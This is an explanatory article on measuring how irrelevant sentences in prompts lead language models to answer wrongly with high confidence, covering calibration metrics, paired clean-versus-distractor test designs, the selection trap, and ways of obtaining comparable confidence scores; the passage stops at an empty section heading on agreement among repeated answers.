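# Measuring confidently wrong answers caused by irrelevant context in language model prompts

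## Confidence, calibration and irrelevant context

A language model's prompt, the text it responds to, often contains more than the question, such as an email thread, a page of search results or a patient's whole file. Some of this material is irrelevant to the answer but can still lead the model to answer wrongly while reporting high confidence.

Suppose someone asks a model: *A gardener plants 4 rows of 6 tulips. How many tulips does she plant?* The model answers 24. They then ask again with one more sentence: *A gardener plants 4 rows of 6 tulips. Her brother is 3 years older than she is. How many tulips does she plant?* This time the model answers 27, with a stated confidence of 95%.

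The harm from the wrong answer, 27, depends on how confident the model is in it. Suppose a nursery uses this model to process orders. Its software ships any order whose quantity has a confidence of at least 90% and sends the rest to an employee. If the model gave the wrong quantity with 40% confidence, the employee would spend a minute fixing it. If it gave the same quantity with 95% confidence, the nursery would ship the wrong order. A score that counts only right and wrong answers treats these two errors as equal.

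People are a weak safeguard here because they usually see the model's prose without a confidence score. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The gap between the participants' confidence and the model's narrowed when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. That remedy works only if internal confidence drops when the answer is wrong. If an irrelevant sentence leads the model to answer 27 and leaves its confidence at 95%, an explanation that reflects that confidence will present the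 wrong answer as nearly certain.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence here means the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model assigns to its answer being correct. A researcher can ask the model for this number or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, and the two methods can give different results.

Calibration is the match between those numbers and the facts. A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct, and similarly for other confidence levels. This is a property of a collection of answers. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in twenty of its 95% confidence answers wrong, so we can't judge a model's calibration from the 27 tulips alone.

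Discrimination is the tendency of right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other, as two made-up models with ten answers each illustrate:

| | Confidence on its 7 right answers | Confidence on its 3 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 each | 0.70 each |
| Model B | 0.99 each | 0.95 each |

Model A is 70% confident in every answer and 70% of its answers are correct, so it has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Model B is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, but its average confidence is about 98% and its accuracy is 70%.

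Model B is probably better for the nursery, provided that somebody has checked its answers and noticed that a cut-off of 0.97 holds back all three errors and releases all seven correct answers. No cut-off is useful for A. But a manager who took B's confidence scores at face value and set the cut-off at 0.90 would ship all ten orders, including the three errors. With irrelevant text, the main problem is that a cut-off that works on tidy prompts may stop working on cluttered ones, if the clutter raises the confidence of wrong answers or lowers that of right ones.

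The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A perfect ECE is zero. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

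### What makes text irrelevant

Text is irrelevant to a question if removing it changes neither the question nor the correct answer. Researchers often call irrelevant text that they have added to a prompt a *distractor*. The clean version of a question omits the distractor, and the distractor version includes it.

The brother's age passes this test. A remark that the third row of tulips is red also passes, even though it is about the tulips, because it doesn't change the correct answer. A sentence that has the gardener plant a fifth row fails, because it changes the correct answer to 30.

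Misleading text, such as a note that a neighbour counted 27 tulips, supports a wrong answer, so it differs from irrelevant text even when the correct answer stays the same. Conflicting text contradicts another part of the prompt or something the model learned in training, so the model's answer depends on which of the two it follows.

The distinction affects how we should interpret an error. A model that repeats the neighbour's count has relied on an inaccurate report, which is sometimes reasonable given the available information. The brother's age can't justify changing the answer or being more or less confident in it.

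### Where the measurements began

Distracting sentences were already known to cause errors in question answering systems. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, extended the idea to large language models solving arithmetic problems. They picked 100 school word problems from GSM8K that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and made variants of each by adding a single sentence from a template. They varied whether the sentence stayed on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned people connected with the problem's characters, and whether its number was similar in size to those already in the problem. They also checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not change the correct answer. The resulting dataset, GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), has 58,052 problems.

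In one example, Maria pays $8 for a bar of soap that lasts two months and wants to know how much she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With one prompting method, the model applied the 10 months to the soap, made a further error, and answered $960. With another, it didn't use the 10 months but failed to account for a bar lasting two months, and answered $96. So a distractor can cause an error even when its number isn't used in the calculation, and a researcher who looked only for that number in the wrong answers would miss some of the effect.

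The table gives the main results for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, on a sample of 4,000 GSM-IC problems.

| Prompting method | Accuracy on the 100 clean problems | Accuracy with an irrelevant sentence | Clean problems solved with every sentence tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example with written-out steps | 95.0% | 72.4% | 6.0% |
| Worked example that splits the problem into sub-questions | 94.0% | 77.5% | 18.0% |
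| Worked example as a Python program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 5.0% |
| No example, only an instruction to think step by step | 44.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% |

The last column looks alarming partly because it is a very strict measure. The sample holds about 40 variants of each problem, and a model that fails any one of them fails the whole problem. A model that got each variant right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 40 right for only about 13% of the problems. The drop between the first two columns is a more reliable finding, although it may also be somewhat inflated. The researchers chose problems that their methods could solve, and perhaps some of those successes were lucky and any change of wording would have undone them.

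That objection applies less well to the differences between kinds of sentence, because those compare one distractor with another. With written-out steps, accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence stayed on topic and 80.7% when it did not. Names that overlapped with the problem's characters also lowered accuracy (68.3% against 76.6%). Two remedies helped to a limited extent. Telling the model that it may ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking a majority vote over 20 sampled solutions raised it to 88.1%.

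The models are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current systems. A more lasting limitation is that Shi and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence. The 22.6-point drop in accuracy, from 95.0% to 72.4%, could consist entirely of hesitant errors that the nursery's employee would have caught, or entirely of errors made with 95% confidence. They used the 20 sampled solutions only to choose an answer, although the level of agreement among them could have served as a rough confidence score.

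Later benchmarks gave researchers more control over the test problems. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated the problems in their GSM-DC benchmark from graphs of linked quantities. This let them set the number of distractors (from 1 to 15) and reasoning steps, and check each step of a model's working automatically. On five-step problems, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen for xAI's Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Final answers were correct more often than these figures suggest, because a single wrong step is enough to fail a solution. This study also measured only correctness, not the models' confidence.

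### Other things called distractors

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) measured accuracy and ECE for nine language models with and without "distractors", a term it uses in the older exam-design sense of wrong options in a multiple-choice question, rather than irrelevant context. Adding these options mostly improved both accuracy and ECE.

In the first condition, the models answered factual questions freely and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. In the second, they chose from a shuffled list containing the correct answer and three plausible false ones written by GPT-4o-mini, and the prompt told them that the correct answer was on the list. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 deliberately hard questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. On TriviaQA, an easier set, its accuracy rose from 90% to 96%, but its ECE worsened slightly, from 0.071 to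 0.083. Chhikara suspects that the options inflate confidence on questions that are already easy. The change of 0.012 might also be noise, since the test used at most 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

These results don't measure the effect of irrelevant text. The list of options fails the removal test because removing it changes the task from picking an answer to recalling one. The list also contains the correct answer, which an irrelevant sentence would not, and blind guessing among four options already scores 25%. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its ECE fell by 41 when the options were listed, which suggests that calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose to meet confidence that was already high.

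Papers use "distractor" in different senses, so a paper's title is a poor guide to what the researchers added to the prompt. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the word in the exam sense of a plausible wrong option. They tested 17 models on medical questions and found that accuracy fell with each additional distractor. Chhikara found that distractors raised accuracy, but started from questions with no options, so adding them made the choice easier. Guo and colleagues started with one right and one wrong option and made the choice harder. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* uses the word for claims that the model generates itself and that then help to correct its stated confidence. *CaliDist* (2026) uses it for irrelevant but plausible information in the prompt, and rescales a model's confidence according to how much its answers and confidence change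 when that information is added.

In an example from Chhikara, a model is asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and names Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence. The recipient was Michio Sugeno. The question had no added distractor. Since models make confident errors even without irrelevant context, showing that such context causes them requires testing the same model on the same questions with and without it.

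## Building matched questions with and without the added text

A paired item is one question put to the same model in two versions, one clean and one with a distractor. To build a set of paired items, a researcher:

1. chooses questions that each have one verifiable answer,
2. writes a distractor for each question, or samples one from existing text,
3. checks that the distractor leaves the question and its answer unchanged,
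4. fixes the distractor's position and length,
5. runs both versions under identical settings.

### Why both versions use the same question

Suppose a researcher gave a model 100 clean questions and 100 different questions with distractors. One group might happen to contain more easy questions. Say the available questions are half easy and half hard, and the model answers 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones correctly. A random group of 100 will contain about 50 easy questions, give or take 5, and each easy question that replaces a hard one adds 0.7 correct answers on average. The mix of questions alone will typically create a difference in accuracy of about 5 percentage points between the two groups, even if the distractors have no effect.

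Pairing removes this error because each question appears on both sides of the comparison. A model can still answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, which adds roughly another 5 points of error in this example. Running each version several times reduces this error.

Pairing also reveals flips, the items that are right in one version and wrong in the other. If the number of correct answers falls from 60 to 55, the model may have gotten 5 more questions wrong, or it may have gotten 20 more wrong and 15 others newly right. The distractor is much more disruptive in the second case, but a test that used different questions for each version couldn't distinguish the two, because the totals would be the same.

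### Choosing questions and distractors

An answer that a program can check, such as a number or a name, keeps the grading simple. Grading an essay requires judgement, and a distractor that appears in the essay may influence the grade. The questions should also vary in difficulty, because a question that the model always fails can't show any harm from a distractor.

Researchers can be sure of the correct answer if they generate the question themselves. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) do this for the arithmetic problems in CogLoadBench, the benchmark in their paper *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. A program picks the names, numbers and operations, writes the problem from a template and computes the answer. The researchers then build matched prompts around each problem, changing one feature of the presentation at a time.

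The choice of distractor depends on what the researcher wants to learn. The table uses the tulip question from the previous section.

| Distractor | Example | What a loss of accuracy would show |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless string | A line of random letters | Extra or odd-looking input can cause errors even when it has no content |
| Random document | A paragraph about lighthouses | Readable text on another subject can cause errors |
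| Unrelated chat history | Earlier messages about a soup recipe | Remnants of another task can interfere with this one |
| On-topic but useless passage | The age of the gardener's brother | The model uses details that look relevant, or loses track of the ones that are |

Random documents imitate a search tool that returns the wrong pages, and chat history imitates a long conversation that changes subject. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used both in its benchmark, NoisyBench, along with on-topic passages. Meaningless strings are rarer in practice but useful as a comparison. Their length needs some care, because models read text in word pieces called tokens, and random letters usually break into more tokens than the same number of characters of ordinary prose.

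On-topic text is sometimes less harmful than unrelated text. Gupta and colleagues surrounded each problem with a fixed number of other problems and varied how closely these resembled it. Averaged over five open models, accuracy on arithmetic fell from 87.8% with dissimilar problems to 79.7% with similar ones. On problems that required following a chain of named substances or objects, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.8%. According to the researchers, the names in the question pointed the model to the right chain.

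*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a model that makes a decision about its input rather than writing an answer. Accuracy was 57% with 800 tokens of encyclopedia sentences added and 42% with 800 tokens of added text resembling the model's usual input. Resemblance to the input seems to matter for this model too, although it is a different kind of system from a chat model.

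### Checking that the text is irrelevant

Text added as a distractor may not be irrelevant. If it contains or hints at the answer, the test will underestimate the harm from irrelevant context, and if it contradicts the correct answer or changes the question, the test will overestimate that harm.

Lee and colleagues gave a language model the question and correct answer and had it write the on-topic passages for most of their tasks. They then filtered out passages that changed the question or its correct answer, as well as passages that stated or implied the answer. This removed 2.7% of the samples and left 2,766. They also searched the random documents and chat histories for leaked answers and found none.

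This kind of filter is easy to run, but it is only as reliable as the model that applies it. The paper also describes the passages for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, inconsistently, as "conflicting" in one place and irrelevant in another. A passage that conflicts with the facts of a question would not count as a distractor here.

Added text can also make a question ambiguous, which is less obvious than a leaked answer. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) added unrelated files to document-editing tasks and used a model to look for five kinds of interference. One was an instruction that could also apply to the added file, such as "merge all CSV files". The tulip question could become ambiguous in the same way. If the added sentence is *Her sister plants 5 rows of 6 tulips*, the "she" in *How many tulips does she plant?* could be either woman. The question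 then no longer has one clear answer, even though the added sentence doesn't contradict anything.

People can also check the text. For *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026), annotators judged whether each document labeled "irrelevant" really gave no support for the answer.

A stronger test is to have independent solvers, either people or models outside the experiment, answer both versions without seeing the answer key. If several of them agree on a new answer when the text is added, the text has probably changed the question. The researcher can also give them the added text and the final question without the facts needed to solve it. If they still do better than guessing, the added text may be leaking the answer.

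However, a solver can fall for a distractor too, so the researcher should read the items on which solvers disagree with the answer key and remove only those that are faulty. Deleting every item that a solver gets wrong would leave items with weak distractors.

Independent solvers might have caught a problem in CogLoadBench's analogy task. The model sees examples of codes changing according to a rule, such as adding an exclamation mark in front, and applies the same rule to a new code. The similar distractors are examples from the same subject area that follow a different rule. The published prompt template doesn't mark which examples belong to the question, so when all the examples are about geography, for instance, a careful person may be unable to tell which rule to apply. Accuracy was 52.3% with dissimilar distractors and 21.0% with similar ones, but some of that drop may come from ambiguous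 questions.

In a study of distractors, a change in accuracy is a limited test of whether the added text is irrelevant. A rise would be a warning that the text leaks answers, but a fall could come from either a faulty distractor or the effect that the researcher wants to measure. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) used this test on a set of high-school statistics questions, sampling 30 answers to each version from each of 26 models. The differences in the number of correct answers centred near zero, which suggests that the added text had no systematic tendency to help or mislead. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't show that each individual text was neutral.

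### Fixing the position and length

Models can be sensitive to where information appears in a prompt, so the distractor should stay in the same position across the conditions being compared. Researchers can put it in the same place in every prompt, or draw a random position for each question and reuse it in every condition, as in *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents. When Gupta and colleagues increased the number of distractors, they kept the target problem at the same relative position and retained all the distractors from the shorter prompts.

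The position of the added text may sometimes matter little. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) tracked the score that a model assigns internally to the correct answer, and found that irrelevant text lowered it by a similar amount whether the text came before the question, after it or in the middle. This would need to be checked again for other models and tasks.

Length is harder to control because the distractor version is always longer. In CogLoadBench, average accuracy on arithmetic was 89.3% when the problem appeared alone and 75.3% when 49 others accompanied it. The other problems may have confused the models, or the models may be worse at handling long prompts. This comparison can't separate the two explanations, because prompt length perfectly predicted which condition a prompt belonged to. Length was no better than chance at predicting whether the distractors were similar or dissimilar,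 so it is unlikely to explain the effects of similarity.

The usual solution is a third version of each question, with neutral filler of the same length as the distractor and in the same position. Suppose that accuracy is 80% on the clean version, 77% with filler and 68% with the distractor. Of the 12 points lost, 3 would have disappeared with any text of that length, and the other 9 come from the distractor's content. In *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of distracting images, the researchers express this as a fraction:

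content fraction = (loss with distractor − loss with filler) / loss with distractor

Here it is (12 − 3) / 12, or 75%. Their filler was a black image of the same size as the distracting one.

Text has no exact equivalent of a black image. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) padded prompts with text such as sentences from old books. That filler is also irrelevant, so the comparison measures how much more harm one kind of irrelevant text does than another. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with a neutral text, repeated to match their word count. Repeated text carries less content than sentences from books but looks stranger. Researchers could use both kinds of filler to check whether the losses agree.

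Comparing two types of distractor allows a neater solution. In *MUDDLE*, each question has its own on-topic documents, and its random documents are the on-topic documents of other questions. The two sets therefore have the same origin and nearly the same length, with medians of 84 and 86 pages with two distractors. A random document can be on topic by chance, which the researchers accept as a source of noise.

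*The Intrusion Pathway* tested added text of 1 to 300 tokens and found that the drop in the correct answer's score levelled off at around 50 tokens. A single short paragraph may therefore be enough for a first experiment.

### Running both versions

Both versions of a question should use the same model, instructions, tools and temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are), and each should start in a fresh conversation. Since providers update their models without changing the name, alternating between clean and distractor versions is safer than finishing one set before starting the other.

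The limit on output length is also worth checking. If a distractor makes a model reason for longer, the model may reach the limit more often, and a grader could mistake the missing answer for a wrong one. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) found that one provider cut off DeepSeek R1 at about 4,000 tokens while another allowed about 16,000. Akimitsu avoided providers with low limits where possible, retried truncated responses, and excluded those that were still truncated from the scores.

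Identical settings don't guarantee identical answers, so it's worth running the clean version again. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends judging the effect of any change to a prompt against such a baseline. Repeated runs of the unchanged prompt show how much the answers vary on their own, and a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words shows how much they vary with any rewording.

### The selection trap

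Testing distractors only on questions that the model already answers correctly may create an apparent loss in accuracy even when the distractors have no effect. Many researchers would like to restrict their tests this way because there is little point in trying to distract a model from an answer it doesn't have.

If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, it gets about 70 right on the first run. The researcher keeps only those 70 and runs them again unchanged. The model still has a 70% chance on each, so it gets about 49 right. Accuracy on the selected questions has fallen from 100% to 70%, even though no distractor was added.

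The researcher selected the questions on which the model happened to be lucky, and it won't be as lucky on the next run. Suppose a distractor lowers the chance of success from 70% to 60%. The model would get 42 of the 70 selected questions right. Compared with the first run, in which it got all 70 right, that looks like a drop of 40 percentage points. Compared with the clean rerun, in which it got 49 right, the drop is 7 answers out of 70, which is the correct 10 percentage points.

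The apparent loss of accuracy depends on how much luck affected the model's first answers. If *p* is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, its expected accuracy when it reruns the questions it got right the first time is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*, with both averages taken over the original set of questions. For the earlier mix of easy questions (95%) and hard ones (25%), this is about 80%, an apparent loss of about 20 percentage points. If the model always answered some questions correctly and always failed the others, there would be no loss.

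*CORE* (2025), a study of training methods for mathematical reasoning, uses a metric called "Retention Under Distractors", which is a model's accuracy on the distractor versions of questions it had solved without distractors. Each model had solved between 65 and 78 of the 140 original textbook exercises. The metric's definition doesn't include rerunning the questions without distractors, so a low score could reflect distraction, lucky answers in the first run, or both.

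The same effect appears without any distractors. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared pairs of language models and found that questions with high accuracy at the start mostly got worse, while those with low accuracy mostly improved. The paper attributes part of this to regression toward the mean, but it also reports differences between subjects that regression couldn't explain.

The simplest remedy is to analyse every question. A researcher who needs to select questions can choose them using one clean run and use a separate clean run as the baseline. Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem. The model may then repeat its answer to the same prompt, but even a harmless extra sentence could change its answer to a question on which it was nearly undecided. At zero temperature, the filler version is therefore a better baseline than the rerun.

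### An example with graduate economics problems

Akimitsu's study illustrates the paired design well because it covers many models and runs every version repeatedly. Its benchmark, the Graduate Economic Reasoning Benchmark (GERB), has 60 microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. The distractor, which Akimitsu calls a red herring, is a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. The median problem is 226 words long, and the median red herring adds 37.

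Akimitsu also varied whether the prompt ended with a request for a complete explanation. Each problem therefore had four versions, with or without the red herring and with or without this request. Each of 38 models answered every version five times. Of the 45,600 planned responses, 45,402 were scored, and the other 198 were truncated or failed calls, spread evenly over the four versions. A language model outside the 38 marked most of the answers, and a second model agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

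| | Accuracy on clean version | Accuracy with red herring | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% | −11.6 |
| Explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% | −13.1 |

Overall, the red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, with a standard error of 2.7 that allows for the repeated use of the same problems and models. Akimitsu describes this as about a quarter of the models' average accuracy over all four versions, but it is closer to a fifth of their 58.7% accuracy on the clean versions. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the red herring, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points.

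Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce the effect of the red herring. With the red herring, the share of explanations whose reasoning matched the worked solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share whose final answer followed from the reasoning hardly changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. Most of the models' errors therefore came at the end of a coherent argument, which would make them hard for a reader to spot. The red herring didn't increase the number of tokens either, so response length would not have helped a reader detect the errors.

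Akimitsu expected models that reason before they answer to notice that the passage was irrelevant. The results don't support this:

| Type of model | Number of models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with red herring | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | −11.4 |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | −12.8 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | −13.9 |

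The differences between the losses are well within the noise (p = 0.67), but that doesn't prove the types are equally vulnerable, especially with only five models in the last group. The comparison also depends on whether losses are measured in points or as a share of each group's clean correct answers. By share, models that reason by default lost 17% and models with no reasoning mode lost 31%. Akimitsu didn't test that difference, but it is safer to say "no protection" about the loss in points than about the proportional loss.

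The types did differ in how consistently they answered. Akimitsu scored each set of five runs by how rarely the final answer changed, with 1 meaning never. The red herring lowered this score by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 for models with no reasoning mode. The models with no reasoning mode also got more problems wrong, so they were apparently repeating the same wrong answers more often. The effect is small, about one fewer change of answer in every twelve sets of five runs. It is still relevant to confidence because some methods treat agreement among repeated answers as a sign that the model is sure.

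GERB lacks two of the controls described above. Akimitsu designed the red herrings to leave the answers unchanged but doesn't report an independent check that they do, and didn't include a version with neutral filler of equal length. The missing filler probably matters less, since the red herrings lengthened the problems by only about a sixth. A red herring that changed the correct answer would be more serious, but on a problem of average difficulty it would lower overall accuracy by at most about one point. About 13 of the 60 problems would have to be faulty to explain the whole 12.3 points.

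### Were the models more confident?

The accuracy results in *Wrong and More Confident* support the "wrong" in its title. The claim that the models are more confident depends mainly on a separate exercise in which they rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10, in a new conversation and with an instruction not to solve it.

On average, they rated the red-herring versions 0.181 points easier than the clean ones. The standard error was 0.100 and the p-value 0.071, so the data are compatible with anything from about 0.38 points easier to very slightly harder. Akimitsu acknowledges that the result is only marginally significant and relies on its direction rather than its size, but the direction is also uncertain.

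The ratings also do not measure confidence in an answer, because the models had not produced one when they rated the problems. A model can think that a problem is hard and still be sure of its solution. The ratings were also poor predictors of accuracy on the clean versions, with a correlation of only −0.185. The models did about equally well on the quarter of problems they rated easiest and on the next quarter.

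The ratings of the clean versions produced a more striking pattern. Akimitsu divided the combinations of model and problem into four groups by these ratings, with the hardest group the smallest:

| Difficulty rating | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with red herring | Change in points | Never solved in ten clean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | −17.6 | 14.2% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | −14.3 | 12.8% |
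| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | −10.2 | 20.4% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | −6.1 | 42.3% |

The loss was nearly three times as large on the problems that seemed easiest. That would be worrying, because people are probably least likely to check those answers. But Akimitsu points out that a model can't do any worse on a problem it never solves, and the share of such cases is three times as high in the hardest quarter as in the easiest. Measuring the loss as a share of clean accuracy partly accounts for this. By that measure, the loss was 26% in the easiest quarter and 16% in the hardest, so the pattern remains but is much weaker.

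Akimitsu also repeated the analysis without the combinations that a model never solved. The average loss rose from 12.6 to 17.1 points, and its relationship with the difficulty ratings weakened. The selection trap may apply here, because the clean runs used to exclude those combinations also provide the baseline. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a certain kind of problem on each independent attempt. If we keep only the cases with at least one success in ten attempts, its clean accuracy will appear to be about 15%, and a red herring that has no effect will appear to lower accuracy by 5 points. GERB's repeated answers were very similar to one another, so the actual distortion is probably smaller. Still, the 12.3-point loss on all the problems is more trustworthy.

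GERB therefore gives good evidence that red herrings make models wrong more often, but very little evidence that they make models more confident. To test this directly, researchers could ask each model for the probability that its answer is correct in both versions of every problem.

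## Obtaining confidence scores that can be compared

There are four common ways to measure a model's confidence in its answer. The table shows each one applied to the wrong answer from the tulip problem, using made-up figures.

| Score | How to obtain it | Example for the answer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | Ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 and divide by 100 | The model writes 95, which gives 0.95 |
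| Answer-token probability | Multiply the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer | "2" had 0.9 and "7" had 0.8, which gives 0.72 |
| Probability normalised over options | Divide the probability of the chosen option by the total for all listed options | 27 had 0.30 and three other options had 0.20 in total, which gives 0.60 |
| Agreement | Ask the question repeatedly and take the share of runs with the most common answer | 8 of 10 runs gave 27, which gives 0.80 |

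Gaps this large also occur with real models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of models under reworded prompts, reports average verbalised confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability on the same questions. A researcher who used verbalised confidence for the clean version of a question and token probability for the distractor version, or the reverse, would mostly be measuring the difference between the two scores.

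Whether confidence appears to rise or fall can depend on which score is used. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured confidence before and after a follow-up message in a conversation. In 172 of 200 cases in a pilot test of Qwen2.5-7B, the probability the model assigned to the answer rose while its verbalised confidence stayed level or fell. Researchers should therefore choose the score before seeing the results, or report more than one.

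### Verbalised confidence

Verbalised confidence is easy to collect from any model, but the numbers cluster on a few round values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those answers were correct.

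When scores cluster at a few values, the number of high-confidence errors depends heavily on the exact threshold. Llama 4 Maverick gave a score of exactly 90 for 36% of its answers, so the wrong answers in that group count as high-confidence errors if the threshold is "at or above 90" but not if it is "above 90". If a distractor moved many scores from 90 to 85, the number of high-confidence errors would drop sharply even though average confidence had barely changed. Clustering can also hide a change, because a model that has become slightly less certain may still write 95.

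Asking for confidence on a coarser scale helps a little. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, for every model they tested. An efficiency of 1 means that confidence captures all the information available from the task itself. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't help, because the models kept giving numbers near the top.

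Whatever the scale, the distractor can change the confidence score without changing the answer, because it is normally still in the prompt when the model generates the score.

### The probability of the answer tokens

Multiplying token probabilities penalises long answers. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power of one over the number of tokens. In the table, "27" has two tokens, so its geometric mean is the square root of 0.72, or 0.85.

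The wording of an answer affects both the product and the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Suppose the distractor leads the model to write "27 tulips" instead of "27", and the extra token has a probability of 0.95. The product falls from 0.72 to 0.68 and the geometric mean rises from 0.85 to 0.88, although the answer is the same.

The problem is worse when the average covers a whole response. For example, if the number in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.40 and the other 19 tokens have 0.99 each, the geometric mean is about 0.95. The answer would count as highly confident despite the model's low confidence in the number. A distractor could raise this score just by making the model write more boilerplate.

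*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model, when asked which lens is thicker at the edge than in the middle, sometimes answered "Concave", sometimes "Concave lens" and sometimes "Convex". The first two answers are correct, but their likelihood scores were 0.82 and 0.59. The wrong answer, "Convex", also scored 0.59.

Requiring a short answer in a fixed format and scoring only its tokens removes most of this problem, unless the model reasons before it answers. If it has just written *24 + 3 = 27, so the answer is*, it will almost certainly write 27 next, because it only has to repeat its conclusion. A probability of 0.999 at that point shows that the answer matches the reasoning, which may itself be wrong.

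Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied this effect in models that process images and text. Reasoning usually improved accuracy but made token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In one example, a model's reasoning converged on 3 inches when the correct answer was 2, and the probability of "3" rose sharply along the way. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that models usually went from having no clear answer to their final one within a single sentence, closer to the middle of the reasoning than to its end.

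Using the final token's probability as the confidence score could easily mislead a study of distractors. If the irrelevant text leads the model's reasoning to a wrong answer, the final token may still have a probability of 0.999, the same as without that text. The researcher would find that the model "remained confident" in its new wrong answer, but the method would have produced that result for almost any answer.

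Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested whether the geometric mean is useful in practice in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*. They worked with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, most of them fine-tuned on a collection of documents, and scored the answers the models gave from memory. They used the scores to pick questions for further training and, with one model, to decide whether to answer from memory, look the answer up or decline. Both uses failed criteria that the researchers had set in advance.

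The second failure is weak evidence against the score. Answers from retrieval were right 73% to 85% of the time, and answers from memory 6% to 8%. Memory succeeded where retrieval failed on at most 14 of 2,860 questions, so even a perfect score could have raised accuracy by only half a percentage point. The training test provides more direct evidence, because leaving the score out of the selection rule did no detectable harm in any of nine runs. Still, the score separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.81.

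The study didn't test whether irrelevant text raises or lowers token probabilities, because the scored answers came from prompts without retrieved passages and the researchers didn't add distractors. It does show how much the form of an answer can affect ECE and AUROC. A faulty prompt template had made one model's answers run to about 45 words. Correcting it shortened them to about 7 words and lowered the ECE from 0.686 to 0.487 and the AUROC from 0.649 to 0.602.

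### Probability over the answer options

Normalising works when the possible answers are known, as in a multiple-choice test. It removes the probability the model gave to irrelevant continuations, such as starting with "The" instead of naming an option.

Normalising can also hide the distractor's effect. In the table's example, the four options had a total probability of 0.50 and the chosen one had 0.30. Suppose the distractor makes the model much more likely to start with a sentence, so the total falls to 0.10 and the chosen option to 0.06. The normalised score is 0.60 in both cases. That is the right result if only the format changed, but it is too high if the model was about to refuse or to name an answer that wasn't listed. Reporting the options' total probability alongside the score would show the drop.

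For questions without listed options, a researcher can show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.08, the score is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.90. Researchers often call this score P(True). Some count it as verbalised confidence, so a paper that uses that term may mean either P(True) or a confidence level that the model stated in its response.

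### Agreement among repeated answers

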